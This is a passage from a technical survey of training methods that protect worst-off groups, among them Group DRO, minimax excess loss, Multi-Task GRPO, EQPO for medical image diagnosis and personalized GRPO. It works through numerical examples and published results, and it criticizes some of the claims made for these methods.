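*Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (Hastings, Jung and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on the celebrity photographs. Each group has only one hair colour, so the original labels contain no noise within groups. The researchers therefore added noise by replacing the labels of half of the dark-haired women and half of the dark-haired men with coin tosses, which made about a quarter of the labels in those two groups wrong. The blond groups kept their correct labels.

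The table shows how many percentage points each group's accuracy fell short of its optimum:

| Group | Group DRO | Minimax excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dark-haired women (noisy) | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Dark-haired men (noisy) | 2.80 | 4.01 |
| Blond women | 14.56 | 6.77 |
| Blond men | 28.89 | 10.00 |

Group DRO brought the dark-haired men 1.2 points closer to their optimum than minimax excess loss did, and the dark-haired women no closer. The blond men, the smallest group, did almost 19 points worse under Group DRO. Average accuracy was similar, at 73.2% for Group DRO and 73.9% for minimax excess loss. On the original labels, the largest shortfall for any group was 10.00 points under both methods, so the difference comes from the noise.

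In a second test, 25 of 50 artificial groups followed one curve with a lot of noise, and the other 25 followed a curve 1 unit higher with little noise. The variance in the noisy groups was between 1 and 2, which is at least the squared distance between the curves. As the coin example would predict, Group DRO learned a curve close to that of the noisy groups, while minimax excess loss learned one halfway between the two.

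The researchers added the noise in both tests themselves, and they chose the second test to make the difference clear. The tests show that noise can mislead Group DRO, but not how often this happens with real groups.

### Estimating what a group could achieve

The obvious way to estimate a group's achievable optimum is to train a separate model for that group. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure that trains the separate models, measures their losses on fresh examples, and then uses those losses as the optima when training the shared model. The paper also proposes a version that trains all the models at the same time, so that the estimates improve as the shared model does.

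Training separate models takes time. On the celebrity photographs, Hastings and colleagues needed about seven and a half hours to train four of them, in addition to five hours for the shared model. A developer with hundreds of preference groups would need to train hundreds of models.

Hastings and colleagues propose a way to avoid this when the loss is a squared error. They train a second network that looks for corrections to the shared model's answers. If the true value is y, the model's answer is h and the proposed correction is f, the second network tries to maximize the average of

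2(y − h)f − f²

Suppose the model answers 0.3 for the coin group. The best correction is 0.2, which moves the answer to 0.5. The average is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.2 − 0.2² = 0.04, which equals the excess loss over the coin's floor of 0.25. The noise doesn't affect this average because no correction can predict the coin, so the developer doesn't have to estimate the floor.

This method took seven and a half hours in total. With the noisy labels, its highest shortfall was 10.00 points, the same as minimax excess loss. With the original labels, its highest shortfall was 15.28 points, compared with 10.00 for the other two methods.

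Any estimate of the optimum is less reliable when a group is small. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on each group's excess loss that, under suitable conditions, shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's sample size. The limit is then ten times as high for a group with 100 examples as for one with 10,000.

The direction of the error depends on how the developer measures the separate model's loss. Mo and colleagues use the lowest loss a model can reach on the group's training examples. A flexible model can memorize a small group's examples, which makes the estimated optimum too low and the group's excess loss too high. If the developer measures the loss on new examples instead, a separate model trained on too little data will do badly, and the estimated optimum will be too high.

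Overestimating a group's optimal loss hides how much the group could improve. Suppose that a small group C has a loss of 0.60 under the shared model and could reach 0.20 with enough good data, but a separate model trained on its few examples reaches only 0.55. If we take 0.55 as the optimum, group C appears to have an excess loss of 0.05, the same as group A, so training gives it little weight too. Unlike group A, which is close to its optimum, group C could improve by 0.40.

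The error can be large. A developer who treated Conneau and colleagues' Swahili-only model as the optimum would have concluded that Swahili speakers had nothing more to gain, even though the joint model scored almost 9 points higher.

### Safeguards for small groups

Konti and colleagues designed their estimate to reduce this risk. Their groups are patients who have had the same combination of medical tests, and the task is to predict a diagnosis or a feature of a scan. For two of their three medical datasets, they use a procedure called nested cross-validation:

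1. Divide each group's training patients into five parts and set one part aside.
2. Compare 14 candidate ways of training a model on the other four parts, using a further round of cross-validation within them.
3. Train the winning candidate on all four parts and measure its loss on the part set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the five parts and average the losses.
5. Subtract a margin that reflects how uncertain the average is.

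Choosing a candidate and scoring it on the same patients would make the estimate too low, so the procedure uses different patients for each step. Some candidates also learn from other groups' patients, which helps when a group has too few of its own.

The margin addresses the opposite error, an estimated optimum that tends to be too high. Konti and colleagues prove that, under ideal sampling conditions, the estimate before the margin is subtracted is on average at least as high as the best loss the candidates could reach. Subtracting the margin lowers the estimate and gives uncertain groups more weight. If group C's margin were 0.20, its estimated optimum would fall from 0.55 to 0.35 and its apparent excess loss would rise from 0.05 to 0.25.

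Sagawa and colleagues had already used a similar correction in Group DRO. Small groups tend to do worse on new data than in training, so the method adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer tunes. In a maximum over groups, adding a number to a group's loss has the same effect as subtracting it from that group's optimum. On the bird photographs, the correction raised the worst group's accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, small groups improved at the expense of large ones.

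### Results with estimated optima

Konti and colleagues compared training on the average loss, Group DRO and minimax excess loss in networks of the same design. The table shows the highest excess loss in any group, so lower is better. The optima are known for the artificial data and estimated for the medical data.

| Data | Average loss | Group DRO | Minimax excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, groups share a test | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.387 |
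| Artificial, groups share no test | 0.289 | 0.270 | 0.124 |
| US health survey | 0.328 | 0.275 | 0.264 |
| Breast scans | 2.587 | 0.177 | 0.165 |
| Four heart hospitals | 0.230 | 0.197 | 0.276 |

The first row is closest to the coin example. The largest group had 4,000 patients and an optimal loss of 1.01, close to the 1.10 that random guessing would give. The smallest group had 100 patients and an optimal loss of 0.15. Group DRO concentrated on the largest group, leaving it with an excess loss of only 0.02, while the smallest group had an excess loss of 0.51. Minimax excess loss reduced the smallest group's excess loss to 0.39.

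This advantage disappears if the neediest group also has the highest loss. In another artificial test, the largest group had 20,000 patients and the smallest only 30. The smallest group was so badly served that it had both the highest loss and the highest excess loss. Both methods therefore favoured it and produced almost the same results, 0.672 for Group DRO and 0.653 for minimax excess loss.

Excess loss helped little on data from real patients. In the health survey, the estimated optima ranged only from 0.242 to 0.279, so subtracting them rarely changes which group ranks as worst off. The optima differed more on the breast scans, but the improvement was still small. Konti and colleagues report no significance tests for these comparisons.

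They do report that their complete method, which also aligns how the model represents patients from different groups, cut the worst group's loss by up to 79% and its excess loss by up to 95%. Those figures match a comparison on breast scans where no two groups shared a view, against a baseline that weights groups by the inverse of their size. Plain Group DRO did slightly better than the complete method there, with a worst-group loss of 1.004 against 1.051. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from protecting the worst-off group, and little from measuring its excess loss.

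The heart hospitals show what can go wrong when groups are small. The four hospitals had 920 patients, and the Swiss one had only 123. The margin lowered its estimated optimum from 0.238 to 0.076. This protects the hospital if its true optimum is low, but if the first estimate was about right, the lower figure makes the Swiss patients appear to need far more help than the model can give them. Training may then neglect the other hospitals, as Group DRO neglects other groups in favour of a noisy one.

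Minimax excess loss had a higher worst excess loss than Group DRO (0.276 against 0.197) but a lower worst raw loss (0.558 against 0.589). Each method therefore did better on the measure the other was meant to minimize. With so few patients, neither method seems to have reliably minimized its own objective on new data. The excess losses in the table also depend on the unreliable optima, so the raw losses are probably the safer comparison here.

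A developer could limit the damage by using excess loss only for groups with enough data to estimate an optimum, and by setting a minimum weight for the rest. The estimates don't have to be accurate if they are all too high by the same amount, because every excess loss then shifts equally and the same group still has the highest. Konti and colleagues prove an upper limit on the harm that depends only on the difference between the largest and smallest errors. But small groups usually have the largest errors, so these differences are likely to matter most for the groups that worst-group training is meant to protect.

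An accurate optimum can also be high for reasons that a developer could change. In the artificial data, the groups came from the same population and differed only in which tests their patients had taken. The largest group had an optimum of 1.01 because its patients had taken only two tests, both very noisy. Patients in the smallest group had also taken two tests that were more accurate, and their optimum was 0.15. No choice of weights could have helped the largest group much, but giving its patients the other two tests would have. A preference group whose user profiles reveal little about what its members want may be in the same position. Its excess loss would be close to zero, so training would give it little weight, even though asking its members a few more questions might lower its optimum.

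## Reasoning tasks and patient groups: giving the weakest more weight

In reinforcement learning, the worst-off group can have the largest weight and still contribute nothing to the update if all the model's answers to its prompts are equally bad. This violates the assumption behind worst-group training that a group with a large weight has a large influence on the model. Two recent versions of GRPO give more weight to weak tasks or groups, one for logic and number puzzles and the other for medical images.

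### Prompts that produce no update

GRPO learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all get the same reward. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the model solves a prompt with probability p. The chance that all n sampled answers score alike is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

With eight answers, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is below 1% for p = 0.5, but 66% for p = 0.05 and 92% for p = 0.01. It is also 66% for p = 0.95, so very easy tasks lose updates too. Sampling 72 answers instead of eight lowers the chance at p = 0.05 to about 2.5%, but more samples don't help if the model can never solve the prompt. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) points out that supervised learning doesn't have this problem, because each training example typically contributes its own signal.

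Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, studied what this does to a model that learns several tasks. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on three kinds of puzzle:

- Countdown, which asks the model to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on a few given numbers
- Zebra puzzles, in which the model works out from clues which property belongs to which house or person
- ARC, in which the model infers a rule from three examples and applies it to a new string of digits

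ARC prompts failed to produce an update much more often than Zebra prompts. DAPO, an existing variant of GRPO, discards prompts that produce no update and draws others. This works well for a single task, but with several tasks it changes each task's share of the batch. If two tasks each supply half the prompts, and 80% of the first task's prompts and 20% of the second's produce no update, the first task makes up only 20% of the resulting batch.

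A prompt that the model never solves can still produce an update if the reward includes anything besides correctness. In Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, a wrong answer in the right format scored 0.1. If all eight answers to a prompt are wrong but seven are well formatted, those seven each get an advantage of 0.38 and the badly formatted one gets −2.65. The update then teaches the model only about formatting. In their three-task experiment, they avoided this by discarding every prompt whose answers were all wrong or all right. With nine tasks, they used a looser filter that kept prompts whose answers differed only in format.

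### When the worst task takes over

Group DRO sets its weights from each group's loss, but GRPO's loss can't serve this purpose. It can be zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong, so a task the model has mastered may look the same as one it always fails. Ramesh and colleagues therefore set the weights from the average reward Jₖ on each task k. Each task has an adjustable score, and its weight zₖ is the exponential of that score divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tasks. After each step, the score changes in proportion to

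zₖ(J̄ − Jₖ)

where J̄ is the weighted average reward. Tasks below the average gain weight, and tasks above it lose weight.

Used alone, this rule put nearly all the weight on whichever task was worst until another task became worse. Countdown got almost no weight after the first steps. The maximin aim implies this if the developer applies it to every step, since any weight on a better task takes weight away from the worst one.

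To prevent the collapse, the researchers replaced Jₖ in the formula with

Iₖ + λJₖ

where Iₖ is how much GRPO's objective for task k improved in the last step, and λ sets how much the level of reward counts. Tasks with a low total gain weight. The choice of λ can decide which of two tasks that is:

| Task | Reward | Improvement | Total at λ = 0.2 | Total at λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but improving | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
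| Better but stalled | 0.60 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.72 |

At λ = 0.2, the stalled task gains weight and the weak task loses it, even though the stalled task's reward is twice as high. At λ = 1.2, the weak task gains weight.

The second part of the repair is a sampler that makes the weights take effect. For each batch, it sets how many useful prompts, meaning ones that produce an update, each task should supply. It draws three times as many prompts as the batch needs, with extra draws for tasks whose prompts often produce no update, and discards the prompts that aren't useful. If a task is still short, the sampler draws again, for up to ten rounds with three tasks and two rounds with nine. It never increases a task's draws by more than a factor of five.

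### What the repair achieved

Ramesh and colleagues tested the two parts separately on the three puzzles. The table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Training | Worst task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.3 | 52.0 |
| GRPO with adaptive weights only | 41.9 | 43.9 |
| DAPO | 52.6 | 65.2 |
| GRPO with the new sampler and equal weights | 54.6 | 68.9 |

The complete method, Multi-Task GRPO, reached 58.8% on the worst task at λ = 0.25, 28 percentage points above GRPO. The sampler alone, with equal weights, gained 24 of those points. So the weakest task seems to have suffered mainly because it wasn't getting its intended equal share, and much less because an equal share was too small.

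Adaptive weights without the sampler did poorly on average because ARC had a weight of about 0.80 but supplied only about 45% of the useful prompts. As a result, the other tasks lost influence, while ARC gained less than intended.

The sampler made each step about 10% slower than with DAPO. Even so, after 80 hours of training, worst-task accuracy was 53.6% for Multi-Task GRPO at λ = 0.2, 43.2% for DAPO and 34.5% for GRPO. Average accuracies, in the same order, were 60.6%, 59.4% and 53.7%, so on these puzzles the weakest task improved without lowering the average.

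The nine-task experiment used an easy, a medium and a hard version of each puzzle. At λ = 1.2, worst-task accuracy was 46.3%, about 6 points above DAPO and 16 above GRPO, but raising λ lowered average accuracy. At λ = 0.1 and 0.3, the model did better than DAPO on the hard tasks and worse on the easy ones. Ramesh and colleagues explain that hard tasks usually improve more slowly, so a rule based mostly on improvement favours them.

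The paper's score for balanced progress was highest at λ = 0.1, partly because the score averages each task's relative change in accuracy. A rise from 10% to 20% therefore counts as +100%, while a fall from 90% to 80% counts as only −11%. A utilitarian developer would treat those two changes as equal in size if accuracy measured welfare.

The method also worked on larger models. Ramesh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, ARC, and questions in chemistry and physics. Accuracy on ARC, the worst task, was 15.0% with GRPO, 25.0% with DAPO and 37.6% with Multi-Task GRPO at λ = 0.2.

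### A task that cannot improve

All these tasks responded to extra training, and Ramesh and colleagues didn't include one known to be impossible. Their formula suggests that an impossible task would have a total of zero at every λ, because its reward and improvement would both be zero. Unless another task was getting worse, that would be the lowest total, so the impossible task would gain weight after every step. Measuring improvement makes this problem worse at low λ, because the rule gives more weight to tasks that aren't improving.

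The sampler would then waste a lot of computation. In the three-task experiment, a batch had 32 prompts, so each round drew 96 prompts and generated 72 answers to each, or 6,912 in all. If one task could never supply a useful prompt, the sampler would run all ten extra rounds at every step and generate up to eleven times as many answers as in a single round. If that task's weight reached 90%, the other tasks' share would be only about three of the 32 places, and most of the rest would stay empty.

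Ramesh and colleagues also tested a simpler way to prevent collapse, which steadily pulls the weights back towards equality. This would limit how much weight an impossible task could take. On three tasks, a strong pull matched the improvement rule's worst-task accuracy and had a higher average, mainly because accuracy on Countdown was higher. On nine tasks, it lowered worst-task accuracy below DAPO's. Limiting the weight on impossible tasks therefore also meant giving less help to weak tasks that the model could still learn.

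The same danger arises if the groups are defined by difficulty. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies worst-group training to bins of prompts, which can be sorted by difficulty and re-sorted during training. Prompts that the model can never solve would collect in the hardest bin.

### Curricula that leave stuck tasks alone

Another line of research tries to spend training time where the model is learning most. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, measure this by the average size of the advantages, ignoring their signs, because larger advantages produce larger updates. With rewards of 0 and 1, a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one has −p/√(p(1 − p)). Weighting the two sizes by how often they occur gives

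2√(p(1 − p))

This is 1 when the model succeeds half the time, 0.6 at a success rate of 10% or 90%, and 0 when it always or never succeeds. The program keeps a running average of this value for each type of problem and samples types with high averages more often. A task the model has never solved therefore gets few prompts, whereas Multi-Task GRPO would give it more and more.

Chen and colleagues used a curriculum to train a 3-billion-parameter model on nine combinations of puzzle and difficulty, then tested it on harder puzzles than it had seen. Compared with random sampling, the curriculum raised accuracy from 25.4% to 31.2% on Zebra puzzles, from 25.1% to 32.7% on ARC and from 41.8% to 42.8% on Countdown. But Ramesh and colleagues found that it kept favouring Countdown after the model had become good at it, and that it gave lower worst-task accuracy than their own method. Both results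 are plausible, because a curriculum can beat random sampling on every task and still neglect the weakest one.

Large advantages are also a poor reason to sample a group more often when its rewards are noisy. If a preference group's ratings were decided by coin toss, about half the answers would get a reward of 1, whatever the model did. The formula would give this group the highest possible score, so training would sample it more than any group with informative ratings.

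Learning progress is a better test in this case because it measures change in the success rate. A group with random ratings stays at 50%, so its progress is zero. The survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as an attempt to separate failures that practice could fix from failures it couldn't. Many such methods use the absolute size of the change, so that training also returns to goals on which the model is getting worse.

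Unlike the tests of Multi-Task GRPO, *MAGELLAN* (Gaven, Carta and colleagues, 2025), a study of learning progress, included impossible goals. It trained a small language model in a text game where the model could pick up objects, grow plants and feed animals. Of the 25,000 goals, 80% were impossible, such as growing a lion in a scene without the water needed to grow plants. Only 0.1% involved growing carnivores, the hardest goals the model could achieve. A second network predicted the model's success rate on each goal from the goal's wording, and the program chose goals according to how much these predictions had recently changed.

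After 500,000 attempts, the model succeeded at least 90% of the time in all four categories of achievable goal. Neither uniform sampling nor a version that tracked each goal separately reached that level. A version that used categories supplied by the researchers learned even faster, because all the impossible goals were in one group and were easy to discard. If a developer already knows that a request is impossible, labelling it as impossible is more efficient than relying on training to identify it.

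A program may stop choosing a goal that the model could have learned. In one training run that Gaven and colleagues examined, the second network classed a few carnivore goals as impossible, probably because the model hadn't fully mastered that category. Their method reduces this risk by still choosing some goals at random, at a rate that falls from 100% to 20%. With 80% of the goals impossible, about 16% of attempts late in training would still go to impossible goals. The equivalent for preference groups would be to give each one a small minimum share of training and check whether its results start to change.

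The harm from impossible goals depends on what the model learns while attempting them. *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023) removes goals that seem unreachable or outside the agent's control, because they can "distract and hog capacity". But in *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), an agent given 100 nonsense goals and 14 real ones still learned varied behaviour, though it did worse than agents that chose their own goals. An agent in a game can discover something useful while pursuing a goal it never reaches, but a language model trained with GRPO gets no such benefit when all its answers score zero.

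Excess loss is a third way to decide when to stop giving a task extra weight. *AutoMixAlign* (Corrado, Katz-Samuels and colleagues, 2025) measures how far the shared model's loss on each task exceeds that of a specialist model, so a task gets no extra weight once the shared model matches its specialist.

### Patient groups of unequal size

The second version of GRPO is designed to make a medical model equally accurate for different groups of patients. In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained models to examine a medical image, write out their reasoning and give a diagnosis. The seven datasets had about 280,000 samples, including chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of skin lesions. A correct diagnosis scored 1 and a wrong one scored 0. The patient groups were men, women and four age ranges.

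EQPO, short for Equitable Group Relative Policy Optimization, starts from the usual GRPO advantages and divides each by

√N × r̄

where N is the number of samples from the patient's group and r̄ is the group's mean reward. It also divides by the same quantity for the whole dataset, and then rescales all the advantages in the batch to a standard spread. Small groups and groups with low rewards thus get a larger signal per patient.

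Suppose two groups have the same mean reward, but one has 100 times as many patients as the other. Under GRPO, the small group contributes about 1% of the signal. Under EQPO, a group of N patients contributes N/√N = √N in total, so the groups contribute in the ratio 1 to 10, and the small group's share rises to about 9%. Temperature sampling at T = 2 gives the same share to a language that has a hundredth as much data as another.

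The mean reward has only a modest effect unless a group does very badly. If two groups of equal size have mean rewards of 0.8 and 0.5, each patient in the second group gets 1.6 times as much signal as a patient in the first. If the second group stays at 0.5 while the first improves to 1, the ratio rises to 2 and stops there. Group DRO would keep increasing the second group's weight for as long as the gap lasted. EQPO also gives a stagnating group more weight as others improve, but it limits the extra weight unless the group's mean reward is close to zero.

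The formula becomes unstable when a group's mean reward is near zero. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients in the batch, with ten answers per patient. The first group has a mean reward of 0.8. In the second, only one of the 1,000 answers is correct, perhaps by luck, so the mean reward is 0.001 and the multiplier is 800 times the first group's. After the batch is rescaled, that one correct answer has an advantage of about 42, while a typical advantage in the first group has shrunk from about 1 to 0.02. A small constant in the formula prevents division by zero, but it doesn't prevent this imbalance.

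If the last correct answer disappears too, the second group's signal drops from overwhelming to nothing, because all its advantages are then zero and a larger multiplier can't change that. Dai and colleagues criticize GRPO for providing no training signal on cases the model always fails, but EQPO can't learn from those cases either. To do so, it would need something like Multi-Task GRPO's sampler or a more detailed reward.

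Such extreme cases may be rare in these datasets, since several have only two to five possible diagnoses and random guesses are often right. A preference group whose answers all score near the bottom of the scale would be a more dangerous case.

### More equal on some measures

The comparison with GRPO on QoQ-Med3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, includes eleven measures. F1 combines the share of real cases the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. The last column shows EQPO without age or sex information.

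| Measure | GRPO | EQPO | EQPO without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lower is better* | | | |
| Predictive parity gap | 16.63 | 22.66 | 30.59 |
| Gap in share of real cases found | 10.38 | 5.49 | 5.70 |
| Gap in false positive rate | 8.47 | 5.24 | 5.78 |
| Spread of F1 across groups | .0467 | .0262 | .0356 |
| Largest F1 gap | .0918 | .0526 | .0715 |
| Spread of accuracy across groups | 4.76 | 4.53 | 3.91 |
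| Largest accuracy gap | 10.05 | 9.28 | 7.85 |
| *Higher is better* | | | |
| Accuracy | 76.62 | 78.66 | 79.20 |
| F1 | .3008 | .3020 | .2944 |
| Accuracy, reduced for spread | 73.15 | 75.25 | 76.22 |
| F1, reduced for spread | .2873 | .2943 | .2843 |

EQPO improved ten of the eleven measures. The exception, predictive parity, compares how often positive diagnoses are wrong in different groups. The gap between the worst and best groups grew from 16.63 percentage points under GRPO to 22.66 under EQPO. EQPO detected disease more equally across groups, but the reliability of its positive diagnoses varied more between them. A patient deciding whether to have a biopsy might care more about that variation in reliability than about the more equal detection.

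The result varied with the model. On the general-purpose Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, the spread of F1 halved from .0463 to .0229, but the predictive parity gap again grew, from 11.39 to 16.80. On MedGemma-4B, the parity gap fell from 22.42 to 11.67. Its spread of F1 fell only from .0418 to .0383, and the gaps in cases found and in false positives grew slightly. F1 and accuracy became more equal across patient groups on all three models.

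Dai and colleagues prove that EQPO reduces the spread of accuracy across groups, but the proof assumes that all groups start with about the same accuracy. It therefore covers a group that lags because it is small, but not one that lags because its images are harder to diagnose.

For individual groups on MedGemma-4B, F1 rose in 25 of 33 cases, fell in seven and stayed the same in one. Some of the losses were large. These are the results by age for HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions:

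| Age | GRPO | EQPO |
|---|---|---|
| 18–25 | .383 | .302 |
| 26–50 | .262 | .186 |
| 51–75 | .222 | .309 |
| 76 and over | .185 | .196 |

The gap between the best and worst groups narrowed from .198 to .123, but mostly because the best group's score fell. The lowest score rose by only .001, from .185 for the oldest patients to .186 for those aged 26 to 50, who had been second best. The average across the four groups fell from .263 to .248. If F1 measured welfare and the groups counted equally, GRPO would be better on the utilitarian aim, while EQPO would be better on maximin and leximin, though only by .001.

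### Groups formed from low rewards

Hospitals often don't record demographic details, so EQPO can also form its own groups. For each image, it lists the rewards of the model's ten answers, then uses a standard clustering method to group images with similar lists. Small clusters with low rewards then get a larger training signal.

These clusters matched the patients' real demographic groups only loosely. The agreement was 0.109, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is a perfect match. In the mammography data, patients aged 76 or over made up 33% of one cluster and 3% of the other, so even the first cluster was mostly younger patients.

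Much of the benefit may not depend on finding the right groups. The spread of F1 on QoQ-Med3-8B was .0448 with no clusters, .0389 with random clusters and .0356 with clusters based on rewards, so random clusters achieved nearly two thirds of the reduction. One reason may be that the reward-based clustering takes account of the order of the ten answers, which is arbitrary. An image that the model gets right only on the first five tries has the same success rate as one that it gets right only on the last five, but their lists of results differ in every position.

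A low reward can also come from a wrong label rather than a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the model diagnoses a mislabelled image correctly in nine of ten tries. Those nine answers score 0, and the one wrong answer, which matches the label, scores 1. An image from a neglected patient, whom the model diagnoses correctly only once in ten tries, gets the same mix of rewards. In both cases, GRPO gives the rewarded answer an advantage of 3 and the others −0.33, so the model learns the right diagnosis for the neglected patient but the wrong one for the mislabelled image.

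EQPO can greatly amplify the effect of a small cluster's labels, whether they are correct or not. In the HAM10000 data, the average multiplier was 2.113 for the small cluster and 0.001 for the large one, a ratio of about 2,000. If the small cluster contains many labelling errors, they could outweigh thousands of correctly labelled images in the large one. Dai and colleagues acknowledge a related problem, that clusters may reflect the scanner type or the hospital instead of the patients' demographics.

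Before increasing the low-reward cluster's weight, a developer could check its labels by asking specialists to re-read a sample of the images. Some datasets also record how doctors confirmed each diagnosis. In PAD-UFES-20, another skin dataset, biopsies confirmed all the cancers and more than half of the other conditions. If unconfirmed labels were much more common in the low-reward cluster, correcting them would be a better use of effort than giving the cluster more weight.

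## Preference clusters: giving each group of users its own reward scale

One preference group's rewards can be higher than another's for reasons unrelated to how much its members care. Its reward model may tend to give high scores, or its requests may be easy to meet. One remedy is to compare each group's rewards only with that group's own past rewards. The idea comes from work on video games, where Hessel, Soyer and colleagues (2018) used it to train a single network on 57 Atari games in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*.

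### Fifty-seven games on one scale

Atari games score on very different scales. The average return, a discounted sum of future rewards, passed 2,500 in Crazy Climber during training and never went above 15 in Bowling. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the size of an update is proportional to the return, so high-scoring games dominate the shared network. Researchers usually capped the size of each reward, but this changes the goal, because the network then learns to collect many rewards instead of large ones. Capping also doesn't correct for differences in how often games give rewards.

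PopArt keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the returns in each game, with older returns gradually counting for less. It trains the network on

(return − μ) / σ

minus the network's own prediction of this number for the current screen. Hessel and colleagues wanted every game to have a "similar impact" on learning.

"Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt" scored each game so that random play was 0% and a human player was 100%. PopArt raised the median score across the games from 59.7% to 110.7% with capped rewards, and from 0.3% to 107.0% with the original rewards. A control network with a separate prediction for each game but no rescaling did slightly worse than the original network, so the rescaling produced the gain. The median doesn't measure how the network did on its worst games.

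### Personalized GRPO

Wang and colleagues, at Apple, brought this approach to language models with personalized GRPO. Each prompt comes with information about the user, and each user belongs to a preference group p. The model samples several answers for that user, and each answer with reward R receives the advantage

(R − μₚ) / σₚ

where μₚ and σₚ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards that group p has received so far. Unlike PopArt, the method counts old rewards as much as new ones. While a group has too few rewards for a reliable deviation, it uses statistics from the current batch.

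Suppose a user group's past rewards have a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and four new answers to a prompt score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. GRPO compares the answers with their own average of 0.5 and gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Personalized GRPO uses the user group's mean and standard deviation instead, and gives −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The second answer's advantage becomes positive because its score is below the average for this prompt but above the user group's average.

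Wang and colleagues show how the two kinds of advantage are related. If the new answers have mean m and deviation s, then

personalized advantage = (s/σₚ) × GRPO advantage + (m − μₚ)/σₚ

In the example, s is 0.224, so the first term multiplies the GRPO advantages by 1.12. The second term adds 1 to all four advantages because rewards on this prompt were higher than usual for the group.

The argument for personalized GRPO is that it provides "equitable learning signals", whereas GRPO favours dominant preferences and suppresses those of minorities. Part of this argument, that GRPO averages rewards from different groups together, does not match the published algorithm. All the answers in a set are for the same user, so GRPO never compares a minority user's rewards with a majority user's. A large group can still dominate because it supplies more prompts, and personalized GRPO does not correct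 for that.

### The example of three groups

Wang and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with three equally common groups, whose answers pass a test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. They measure a group's signal by the average size of its advantages, as Chen, Lu and colleagues did for their curriculum. Under GRPO, the signals are 0.60, 0.60 and 1.00. They conclude that GRPO favours the group with the moderate pass rate and that their method corrects this.

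In this example, it doesn't. If every prompt in the second group has a pass rate of 10%, the group's historical mean is 0.1 and its deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. A passing answer gets an advantage of 0.9/0.3 = 3, and a failing one gets −0.1/0.3 = −0.33. The average size is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.33 = 0.60

The same calculation gives 0.60 for the first group and 1.00 for the third. The two methods use the same mean and deviation here, so they produce the same signals. They would differ only if the samples of answers were small, the prompts varied within a group, or the history lagged behind the model.

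### A weighted sum of the groups' rewards

To see what personalized GRPO aims for, let g be the gradient of the log-probability of an answer, which is the direction that makes the answer more likely. The update multiplies g by the advantage and averages over the sampled answers. For group p, its expected value is

(average of R × g)/σₚ − (μₚ/σₚ) × (average of g)

The average of g over all the model's possible answers is zero, because their probabilities add up to 1. The average of R × g is the ordinary gradient of the group's mean reward. The expected update is therefore that gradient divided by σₚ. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for single prompts under GRPO.

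This calculation leaves out the clipping rule, which limits how much one update can change an answer's probability, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Wang and colleagues found that clipping almost never took effect in their runs.

Personalized GRPO therefore trains on a weighted sum of the groups' average rewards. A group's weight is its share of the prompts divided by the standard deviation of its rewards, much as uncertainty weighting gives less weight to noisier tasks. Unlike Multi-Task GRPO, the method doesn't raise a group's weight because its rewards are low, so it isn't a maximin rule.

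With pass-or-fail rewards, the standard deviation depends only on the group's pass rate. Dividing by it gives groups at 10% and 90% a weight of 3.3 and a group at 50% a weight of 2. Davis and Recht (2025) show in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that this weighting is equivalent to maximizing 2 arcsin √ρ instead of the pass rate ρ. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the same formula. Both papers apply it to single prompts under GRPO, but the calculation is the same for a group's pass rate under personalized GRPO if the group's reward history is up to date.

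The table shows how much a rise of five percentage points is worth under this aim and two others:

| Rise in a group's pass rate | Personalized GRPO | Utilitarian sum | Nash (sum of logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Personalized GRPO gives a gain for the best-served group more weight than the same gain for the worst-served group. Few theories of fairness, if any, would support this weighting.

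Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any such rescaling to the plain pass rate. They add that if a model can learn to answer every question correctly, all the rescalings have the same best solution. The weights therefore matter most when the model cannot fully satisfy every group.

### The difficulty bias

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, had already criticized GRPO for dividing by the standard deviation of rewards. The division gives the most weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, which they call a question-level difficulty bias. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO, subtracts the average reward but does not divide.

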